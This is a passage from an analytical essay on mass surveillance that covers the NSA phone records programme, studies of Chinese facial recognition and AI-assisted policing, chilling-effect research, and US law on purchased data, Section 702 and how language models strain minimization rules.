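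Congress restricted the project in early 2003 through a measure that Senator Wyden sponsored, then cut off its funding that September. The September law let work continue on some of the tools for foreign intelligence but banned their use against Americans. In 2006 the National Journal reported that important parts of the project had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new code names. Nobody has shown that the government went on to build the system Poindexter described, but much of the research survived, and private data brokers kept collecting the records that such a system would have needed.

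### The phone records programme

While Congress was publicly debating Poindexter's project, the NSA was already secretly collecting Americans' phone records. The agency began in October 2001 on the president's authority. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act and on orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved the collection of nearly everyone's call records. One of the main reforms of the 1970s, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, had created that court. Democracy Now! credits the Church Committee with bringing about the law.

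The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the watchdog that Medine chaired, showed in its 2014 report how quickly a three-step search from one approved number grows. If every number has 75 new contacts, the search reaches:

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

The rule about starting numbers was a weaker protection than it sounded. The NSA used about 300 starting numbers in 2012. At that rate, a year's searches could reach more than 120 million numbers, though many of the chains would overlap. The results went into a separate database, where analysts could search for anyone without showing any further suspicion.

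The agency did not always follow the rule, either. In early 2009 it told the court that it had been checking incoming records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. The court tightened its supervision, but the public learned of this only after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

The board then examined the programme's value, with access to classified files. It reviewed a dozen cases that the government had presented as successes, and found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorist threat against the United States. The programme had not helped uncover any unknown plot either. It had identified one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego whom a jury convicted in 2013 of helping to send about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. He had not been planning an attack, and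 the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that collecting his phone records had been illegal, but let his conviction stand because the records had contributed so little to the case.

The main reason for this result, according to the board, was that the records mostly duplicated what the FBI could learn by asking phone companies about particular suspects. Ball thinks the NSA had more data than it could handle. That may be true of the agency as a whole, but it does not explain this result, because computers followed the chains of contacts quickly and a few hundred starting numbers a year is a manageable load. For finding terrorists, the programme is evidence against step 3, because it was not short of labour. It is much weaker evidence about a government that wants to know who its critics talk to, since critics are common and the records would contain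 nearly all of them.

The board concluded by three votes to two that the programme had no proper legal basis. In May 2015 an appeals court agreed, and in June Congress ended bulk collection. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records and the NSA could obtain those of numbers within two steps of an approved number. In 2017 the agency still collected 534 million records from searches on 40 targets. The next year it deleted everything it had gathered under the new system, because companies had sent it records it was not entitled to. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the law behind it lapsed in 2020. The board found that the new system had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

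Just Security argues that bulk collection has since moved to the commercial market. This is broadly right, because Congress ended one programme but left agencies free to buy other data that can reveal as much.

### Repeated abuse, or repeated reform

Faiza Patel, in Just Security, treats the Army's files as a warning about what the Pentagon might do with language models. The history supports her concern. Several agencies spied on lawful political activity for decades, under presidents of both parties, and the NSA used its new search tools on protesters within a few years of getting them. But the evidence doesn't show that abuse followed whenever the capacity existed. The NSA held most Americans' call records for 14 years. It broke its own rules, but the oversight board found no evidence of bad faith, and nobody has shown that the agency used the records against political opponents. Secret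 misuse is hard to rule out, but after Snowden this programme received more outside scrutiny than almost any other.

The public eventually learned of all these programmes, all of them ended, and the United States did not become a police state. But SHAMROCK lasted 30 years, COINTELPRO 15 and the bulk collection of phone records 14. Exposure also depended on people who took risks, including burglars, a former captain and an NSA contractor.

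The number of people who know about a programme may affect how long it stays secret. SHAMROCK lasted longest, and in its early days only two or three people knew of it at each of two of the companies, while only three NSA officials at a time were responsible for it. The Army's programme, which had 1,500 agents, became public within about five years. Two cases prove little, but if language models did most of the reading, fewer employees would know anything they could leak. Software can record every search, but this would help investigators only if the agency had to preserve the records and hand them over.

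The absence of a police state is also weaker evidence for the strength of American institutions than it appears. In the 1960s officials had a strong motive to watch their opponents, but their files covered only about 1 per cent of the population. After 2001 the NSA had records on nearly everyone, but it was mainly concerned with foreign terrorism and partly followed the rules it worked under. The government did not have both that motive and such extensive records in either period. The history therefore supports a moderate version of step 5, that American officials have repeatedly used surveillance against lawful opponents, and that courts, Congress and the press have usually stopped them, often after a decade or more. It offers little guidance on how much damage a government that could read everyone's records might do before it was stopped.

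## Whether surveillance suppresses dissent: China and studies of self-censorship

China is a good place to test the first half of step 5, the assumption that a government can control people by watching them. Its government has a strong motive to suppress opposition and extensive records on its people, a combination the United States has so far avoided. Its police also buy much of their equipment locality by locality, through published contracts, so researchers can compare places that bought a lot with places that bought little.

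### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They took 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software, and found 28,023 by the police and other public-security bodies. In one 2018 purchase, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

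When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition tended to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less facial recognition would therefore be misleading, because places with more unrest tend to buy more of it.

The researchers used the weather to get round this. Suppose people are protesting in several Chinese cities on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one city but not in another. The storm affects how much unrest each city has, but it has nothing to do with what the police there bought last year. From 18 kinds of weather data, a statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted unrest, allowing for whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The researchers could then ask whether the same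 weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form:

Unrest = β₁ × facial recognition + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (facial recognition × weather) + controls + prefecture effect + quarter effect + error

Here "weather" means the amount of unrest that the weather would lead one to expect, and β₃ measures whether facial recognition weakens its effect. The estimates were 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃, so one standard deviation more facial recognition weakened the effect by about a quarter. If good protest weather normally led to four extra incidents, it would lead to three. The researchers ran the same test on other things that might matter:

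| What a prefecture had more of | Change in the effect of weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | About a quarter smaller |
| Police facial recognition together with high-resolution cameras | More than half smaller |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No reliable change |
| Facial recognition in other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 5% smaller, which could be chance |
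| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1% smaller, which could be chance |

The result for cameras supports step 3, since footage seems to have done little to prevent unrest unless the police also had software to analyse it. Police forces that bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, suppliers had produced about 49 per cent more software, and they were more likely to start exporting.

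Only the weather was random, not the purchases of facial recognition, so the study can't fully separate the technology's effects from those of other police work. A police force that invested in it may also have found better informants or arrested more organisers. The estimate is also imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. In average weather, places with more facial recognition had only slightly less unrest than others, so the technology seems to have reduced the peaks in unrest more than the general level.

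Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of leader, and threats, such as boycotts. The study also cannot show whether people stayed at home because they were afraid or because the police had already detained the organisers. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end before the police had capable language models.

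### Arrests instead of benefits

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from a problem the Stasi had: frightened people hide their opinions. A dictator who can't tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example with welfare payments and support for farmers. If surveillance reveals the determined opponents, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everybody else. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more political arrests and fewer public benefits.

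Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. The Ministry of Public Security introduced it in stages, so some counties had a finished system years before others. Xu compared changes in those counties with changes over the same period in counties still waiting for theirs. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed differences between the two groups and any trend they share.

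After a county completed its system, its spending on public security and its number of political prisoners rose, while its spending on welfare and agriculture and its provision of other public goods fell. The ministry may have started with counties where it expected trouble, which could also explain the rise in political prisoners. Xu tried to allow for this by comparing counties with similar histories, and the results held, but this method can't account for differences that don't appear in the data.

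This is fairly direct evidence for step 5, because local governments that learned more about their citizens arrested more of them. It also means that people who never criticise the government may have reason to care whether it can identify its critics.

### Cameras, grid workers and police databases

China's surveillance system works less smoothly than its reputation suggests. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and found that the coordination of the country's cameras was "partial at best". The equipment is also getting old. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, cites analysts' estimate that the first generation, from the mid-2010s, cost 300 billion yuan, or about $44 billion. The 12 recent police tenders the newspaper reviewed were far smaller, at roughly 1 million to 10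 million yuan per district. One town in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or about $760 a camera.

Some local governments cannot easily afford even this. Newer cameras can cost up to three times as much as the old ones, and some customers have paid late or not at all. In 2024 Hikvision, China's largest video-surveillance company, pulled out of five contracts in Xinjiang. A person with direct knowledge attributed the withdrawal to payment problems. Many police forces are therefore keeping their old cameras and replacing only the computers that process the video.

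Some cities have gone further in connecting their systems. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the "City Brain" in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The system tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to breaches of rubbish rules, and in 2021 foreign media reported that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. One town in the district ordered software to spot illegally parked vehicles and sound an alarm when a crowd gathered. A police newspaper reported that a similar system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

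Much of China's surveillance system consists of people who can visit an address. Officials divide neighbourhoods into cells, often of a few hundred households, and assign each to a grid worker, who checks on residents, deals with disputes and reports problems. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe the result as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. Minxin Pei estimates that there are also millions of informants, so cameras have not replaced human watchers.

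The government has combined technology and labour most thoroughly in Xinjiang. Early versions of its police platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, but according to Ryan and colleagues, the police had orders to follow the platform without question.

### The social credit score that does not exist

In China, "social credit" is a loose name for many separate schemes, and a large part of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes, keep their licences and follow safety rules. Specialists such as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee, in work for the German think tank MERICS, have shown that the government does not give every citizen a single national score that rises with good behaviour and falls with bad, though many people outside China believe it does.

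The part that affects individuals most is probably the courts' blacklist of people who have not obeyed a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. People on it can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Lao Duan, the man whose face appeared on a screen in Beijing after he failed to repay his loans, was probably on it. The punishment is harsh, but a court imposes it for a particular debt, not for general conduct.

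Some towns experimented with points. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each resident at 1,000 points and added or deducted points for particular acts. These schemes were local, and the central government later restricted the penalties officials could attach to them. Sesame Credit also gives people a score, but it is a private scheme from the company behind the payment app Alipay.

The mistaken picture exaggerates how well China has linked its records and draws attention to the wrong danger. A court blacklist reveals little about anyone's politics. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) warns about profiles that estimate a person's "political risk" before they act publicly. A language model could write such a profile from messages and travel records without giving anyone a score.

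### Chinese police and censors using language models

The clearest use of language models so far is to search video. With Hikvision's latest products, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and retrieve the matching footage, according to Olcott. The previous system needed a picture to search automatically. An industry executive said the new search was already saving a lot of time for police in Hangzhou, where Hikvision is based.

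This helps the police find someone faster once they have decided to look. The government also wants them to predict trouble, and in 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police forces to upgrade their equipment to do so. Pei told Olcott that the old system was reactive and poor at understanding the intentions of people who were not already under explicit surveillance. The new cameras can raise an alarm about a growing crowd, erratic driving or someone lingering by a bridge, but they detect what people are already doing, so a crowd alarm is of little use for preventing a protest from forming.

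Police forces are also trying models that can read their files. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had added R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to help process data. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also lists report writing among the uses police are exploring. Some of these announcements came within weeks of R1's release and may have been mainly publicity. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in city surveillance is still at an early stage.

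AI models already have some influence on later stages of the criminal process. Shanghai's prosecutors use a system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the system would pursue has to explain why and fill in an approval form for a superior. Having to justify disagreement but not agreement will probably make officials disagree with the system less often. In Fujian province, the prison authority says it is using DeepSeek to map prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments.

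Censorship is more automated than policing. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, have built systems that scan text, images and video and remove banned material within seconds, and they sell such tools to smaller companies bound by the same rules. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still needed people to judge satire, coded language and changes in what was politically sensitive, and to read minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. The government is paying for models in those languages because companies have little commercial reason to develop them, so the need for human readers may not last.

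OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) provides further evidence from ChatGPT accounts. One user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would have compared transport bookings with police records to warn officials when people on a list were travelling. Another user wanted publicity material for a tool that would scan Western social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used either tool.

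OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the reports, one province had 300 people on this work, and its teams had tried out Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, on their own computers. The teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts.

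The methods resembled those of the Stasi. Operators spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian. They impersonated critics online and filed false complaints to get their accounts suspended. The user also described how officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. OpenAI found online posts that matched several of the user's claims, including the fake obituary, but could not check many of the others.

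The results were mixed. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. Several of the targets were still posting in November 2025. Other dissidents had become less active or given up entirely, according to the reports. That is more plausible than wide reach, because harassment can wear down one person even if nobody else sees it. Even with easily generated text, the work remained labour-intensive if one province really needed 300 people to do it.

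### Self-censorship in democracies

People may also hold back lawful speech or action without any visit from the police, because someone might be watching. This is called a chilling effect. Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 let researchers look for one, since millions of people learned at about the same time that the American government might be monitoring their internet use.

Jon Penney published the best-known of these studies in 2016. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security watched for on social media. He followed their traffic for 32 months. Monthly views had risen from about 2.2 million to 3 million just before the disclosures, but fell back to 2.2 million within two months. More than a year later, they were still below 2.5 million.

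Part of that fall may have had nothing to do with surveillance. Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, which probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism that spring, and their interest would have faded by the summer anyway. This doesn't explain as well why traffic stayed low for a year. But the study measured page views, not readers' reasons, so it can't show how many people stayed away out of fear.

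Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar but smaller effect in Google searches. They tracked 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each was to get somebody into trouble with the American government. Searches for the riskier terms fell by roughly 5 per cent after the disclosures. The study compared risky terms with harmless ones, so a general change in Google use would not explain the result.

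Experiments can test more directly whether surveillance causes self-censorship. In 2016 Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the government might be monitoring what they did online. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State group and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder mainly affected people who thought such surveillance was justified. They became less willing to speak if they believed that most others disagreed with them. The study was small and measured only what people said they would do, but it suggests that surveillance may silence people with unpopular opinions more than others.

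Sören Preibusch, then a researcher at Microsoft, examined web searches and browsing after the disclosures and concluded in 2015 that people's privacy behaviour had hardly changed, despite continuing news coverage. His finding supports James Ball's impression that most of the world was indifferent. It does not directly contradict Penney, because someone can avoid an article about car bombs without adjusting a privacy setting.

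The effects may have been small because nothing happened to people who ignored the risk. American readers of the al-Qaeda article had little reason to expect a visit from the police, while people in China have more. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two universities in China. Digital surveillance and surveillance by informers both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy. In East Germany, informers seem to have damaged trust for years after the state collapsed. If Xu's result holds outside universities, a government that replaced its informers with software could discourage participation about as well and be resented less.

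### Information, force and loyalty

A more basic objection to step 5 is that a regime's survival depends on force and loyalty, so better analysis of records should make little difference. East Germany's collapse and the protests in Iran both give this objection some support.

China's protests of November 2022 are the best recent test of whether surveillance suppresses dissent. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that Covid restrictions had prevented residents from escaping. Within days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, on some of the most closely watched streets in the world. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some called on Xi Jinping, China's leader, to resign. In early December the government abandoned most of the restrictions. The protests were probably only part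 of the reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy.

The authorities had failed to stop the protests from starting, but the surveillance system worked much better afterwards. According to Ryan and colleagues, the police traced even people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers during the protests, then visited them at home and warned them not to do it again. This could discourage people from joining another protest.

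They may have failed at first because the crowds formed within days, mostly without an organisation that informers could have joined. A language model that read everyone's messages might have detected the anger sooner. But millions of people were angry about the same thing, so a list of them would have been far too long to act on. When discontent is that common, a government needs enough loyal forces to suppress it, or has to make concessions to reduce it.

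The objection is much weaker in ordinary times, because a government with good information needs less force. Firing on a crowd of 70,000 requires many soldiers who will obey a terrible order, whereas detaining 20 organisers a week earlier requires a few dozen officers doing what they consider routine work. Xu's county data fit this explanation, since better surveillance came with more arrests of activists. The findings on facial recognition fit it too, since the technology weakened the effect of favourable weather on protests while police forces hired fewer officers.

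The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* argues that leaders who want to use digital repression must also weigh it against public anger and damage to their reputation. These risks restrain leaders only if people notice the repression, and people would probably notice a blocked website or a mass arrest sooner than a language model reading their messages. Governments might therefore be least restrained before anyone has protested, when surveillance would be most useful to them.

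## Whether the law limits AI analysis of personal records

China's courts offer people little protection against surveillance. American law puts real limits on how the government may obtain records, but far fewer on what it may do with records it already has, and language models make it cheap to analyze them. American officials often cite the law as the reason nobody at home need worry, and the Pentagon maintains that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon is partly right. If it were entirely right, steps 2 and 5 of the six-step argument would fail in the United States, whatever language models can do.

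### Records held by a third party

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that police looking for evidence of a crime need a warrant from a judge. For decades the Supreme Court did not apply this protection to records held by companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court ruled that he could not object, because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In 1979 it ruled the same way on the telephone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. On a strict reading, it would leave Denise Marsh, the invented bookkeeper, with no constitutional protection for the records her bank, phone company and search engine hold about her.

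The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of shop robberies had made phone companies hand over a suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of such records is a search. It reasoned that the records reveal nearly everywhere a person goes, and that nobody really chooses to share them because a phone produces them whenever it is in use. The Court called its decision narrow. It did not say whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant, and it expressly left aside techniques involving foreign affairs or national security.

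The U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police got a warrant that made Google search its location database for phones that had been within 150 metres. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 people, then longer trails for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's tracking. The Court rejected both arguments, saying that even a short trail can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

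The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid, so it is still unclear whether police can lawfully search everyone near a crime scene, even with a judge's approval. It ruled only on location data. In a dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fall under the third-party doctrine, though he feared that the exception would soon extend to them too. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) similarly concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information. But Fallon, a lawyer writing about the case, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court recently found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

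The rules for Denise's records in December 2026 are roughly these:

| Record | If the government demands it from the company | If the government buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location | Warrant normally needed | No warrant in practice; courts have not squarely decided |
| Search queries | Unsettled | No warrant in practice |
| Bank and card records | No constitutional protection; a subpoena is usually enough | No warrant in practice |
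| Numbers called | No constitutional protection, but a statute requires a legal order | The phone company cannot sell them to the government, but a data broker can |
| Content of emails and messages | Warrant normally needed | A statute generally bars the provider from selling it |

### Why agencies say that buying is different

In both cases the government had forced a company to hand over records. Agencies argue that buying data from a willing seller is different. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. A senior Pentagon official later wrote to Senator Wyden that he knew of no such requirement for information that companies and foreign adversaries can also buy. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) found that most government bodies that had considered the question took this view, though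 some had concluded that the Fourth Amendment applies to purchases.

The agencies' argument has some merit because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A data broker that collects Denise's location for advertisers has therefore not searched her in the constitutional sense. Police may also generally use what a private person finds and offers them. *End-Running Warrants*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, calls this the state action problem.

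But *Carpenter* depended largely on what the records reveal, and purchased records can reveal as much as those the government demanded. Both sides can quote *Chatrie*. Its introduction says that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data, which supports the agencies. Elsewhere it describes police who "access" or "acquire" the data, and it rejects the idea that whatever people share with an app "can be freely passed on to the government". The broader reading fits the Court's reasoning better, because the Court worried that officials could reconstruct anyone's past movements, and they can do that with data they bought.

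Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have treated the location history as Chatrie's own property, since Google's terms called it his information and let him edit or delete it. Most Americans have no such rights over a data broker's records of their movements. Denise lives in California, where registered brokers must delete her data if she asks, so she might have a slightly better claim than someone in Texas.

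Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out that courts have still not directly decided whether the government buying location data is equivalent to demanding it. ZwillGen, a law firm, says it is still unclear what kind of consent would allow a company to sell the data. A decisive case may take years because a person on an intelligence agency's list, unlike a robbery suspect, usually does not learn how he was found. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one surveillance law because the challengers could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages.

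Federal statutes leave the same gap. A 1986 law bars phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give private parties records other than the content of communications. The law does not cover most data brokers, because they do not provide a communications service, so it does not stop them from passing those records to the government.

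*Chatrie* could make buying location data more attractive to police. In July 2025 Google moved people's location histories onto their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. A detective who wants to know which phones were near a robbery now needs either a warrant for another company's data or a subscription to a tool such as Webloc.

### Section 702 and Executive Order 12333

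The law on reading messages is stricter. Agencies generally need an individual court order to intercept an American's communications inside the United States, which is why Wittes could call bulk targeting of Americans "wildly illegal". But agencies also obtain many Americans' messages when they target foreigners.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets agencies make American companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures each year but does not choose the targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025. If an American emails a cousin in Lisbon who is a target, the government gets both sides of the conversation. The NSA calls this "incidental" collection and has refused to estimate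 its volume. The FBI can then search the data for Americans' messages without a warrant. According to Just Security, the court found the FBI's violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". They included searches for political donors and for people arrested during protests.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of US agencies' overseas spying. It allows them to collect communications in bulk without a target or court supervision. In one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center thinks agencies almost certainly collect far more under this order than under Section 702.

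Both authorities require a foreign-intelligence purpose, which is a meaningful limit if officials interpret it narrowly. Patel argues in Just Security that the Trump administration has been stretching this requirement. The administration has designated foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorist organisations. Officials could therefore use foreign-intelligence powers to investigate an American group with even a distant connection to one of them.

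Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. In April the House had voted 235 to 191 to renew it for three years, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. The bill, whose text is in the Congressional Record, provided for a civil-liberties review of the FBI's searches. Congress passed a short extension instead. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that the extension was in exchange for a review to declassify a secret ruling that the surveillance court had issued on 17 March.

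On 11 June a further extension failed by 198 votes to 218. Thomas Massie, one of 19 Republicans who voted against it, demanded a warrant requirement for US citizens (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The vote came amid an uproar over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence (CBS News, *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power*, 2026).

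Collection continued because the law allows it until the court's latest one-year certification expires, on 17 March 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. Companies must still hand over the data. In November the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and the intelligence community asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met.

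*EFF to Congress* (Guariglia, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the subject was too important for a must-pass bill. The Democratic majority that takes over in January would probably want more reform, which helps to explain the hurry. Congress had still not decided the question in early December.

Supporters of Section 702 have a better case than its critics usually admit. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* argues that no other American intelligence tool gets as much oversight, and that Congress's 2024 reforms are working. FBI agents now need a supervisor's approval before they search the data for an American. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though some of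 the drop came before the reforms. But if these figures count only searches that use an American's name or other identifier, they could stay low even if a language model found Americans in other ways.

### How language models affect the minimization rules

Minimization rules are the main protection for Americans whose data agencies intercept. They limit how long agencies keep the data, who sees it and how staff search it. Patel argues in Just Security that language models weaken all three limits.

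Under the retention rules, agencies normally delete Americans' messages after five years unless a senior official determines in writing that they serve a foreign-intelligence purpose. Suppose 200,000 messages are due for deletion, including Denise's email to her cousin. Few agencies could spare the staff to write a reason for keeping each one, but a model could do it overnight. An official who spent one minute on each reason would need more than a year and a half of full-time work, so would probably sign them in batches. Patel also expects analysts to mark more messages as useful in case a model later finds something in them.

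This problem is fairly easy to fix. The rules could require an official to read each message before extending its retention period, which would limit how many an agency could keep. An agency could also use the same model to find and delete Americans' irrelevant messages early, or to estimate how many it holds.

Masking hides Americans' names in intelligence reports behind labels such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, and the agency records the request and its decision. But if a report describes USP1 as a bookkeeper in Fresno who helps run a tenants' group and has a cousin in Lisbon, a model with web access might identify that person without the analyst making a request. AI agents have identified scientists from interviews with the names removed, but an intelligence report may contain much less personal detail than an interview, so agents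 might do worse. Agencies could reduce the risk by having a model try to identify the masked people in each report before distributing it, and by making any revealing details vaguer.

The rules on querying depend on someone typing an American's name or other identifier, but a model that searches by meaning doesn't need one. Suppose an analyst asks who in California has been helping a foreign campaign against a property company. An AI agent could write and run dozens of searches, read the results and return Denise's name without the system recording a search for an American. Patel concludes that a model can evade the limits on access to particular Americans' information "by accessing all Americans' information".

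This is the most serious of the three problems, because Congress has relied on the querying rules to restrain the FBI. A warrant requirement that applied only when someone typed an American's name could have the same weakness.

Some case law supports treating a search of stored messages as an intrusion separate from their collection. In an opinion that became public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment when it searched Section 702 data for a US resident's messages without a warrant, but she refused to exclude the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. If higher courts agree with her, the government might have to justify analysing Americans' messages even when it collected them lawfully.

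### Whether logs could restore the safeguard

Software could make the paper trail more complete than it is now, though Patel worries that models leave an incomplete one. Every search an agent runs is a database request that the system can easily record. A good log would include the analyst's question, each search the agent ran, each message it opened and the answer it gave. The approval rule could then depend on the answer instead of the search term. If an answer singled out an American, the system would withhold it until a supervisor or judge approved.

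Such a system would have to recognise when an answer identifies someone, even if it doesn't name them. For example, anyone in the tenants' group would know who "the bookkeeper who runs the Thursday meetings" was. The system would also have to judge whether that person was American. It would sometimes get this wrong, which would weaken the safeguard but not make it useless.

Somebody also has to read the logs. An auditor could check a random sample, which is much better at exposing common abuses than rare ones. If one question in a hundred were improper, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper question. But if an analyst asked one question about an ex-girlfriend among a million proper ones, the same sample would almost certainly miss it. An auditor could also search the logs for particular kinds of question.

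Logging did not prevent the FBI's violations, but it helped reviewers find them, and the surveillance court and Congress then tightened the rules. Four police agencies in California also logged their plate-reader searches but never audited any, so nobody learned anything from the logs. An agency's own lawyers may be reluctant to report a search that their director wanted, so the reviewer should come from outside the agency.

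Logs could therefore restore much of the safeguard on searches of Section 702 data, where a court already supervises the procedures. They would help less with data collected under Executive Order 12333, because no court would read them and the FBI has no specific rules on searching that data for Americans. Logs would also not stop a search that the rules permit. If the government decided that looking for protest organisers served a valid foreign-intelligence purpose, a perfect log would show only that its analysts had followed the rules.

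### Executive policy and bills on data purchases

The main rules for purchased data are in the Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2024. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data but, as Patel notes in Just Security, does not list location data as sensitive. Each agency must decide whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount of information that reveals their pattern of life. A dataset that tracks 100,000 phones would seem to meet either test, but an agency could argue that advertising identifiers are not names. The framework does not address the possibility that a language model might later link those identifiers to names. It also covers only the intelligence agencies, so it does not govern ICE's purchases.

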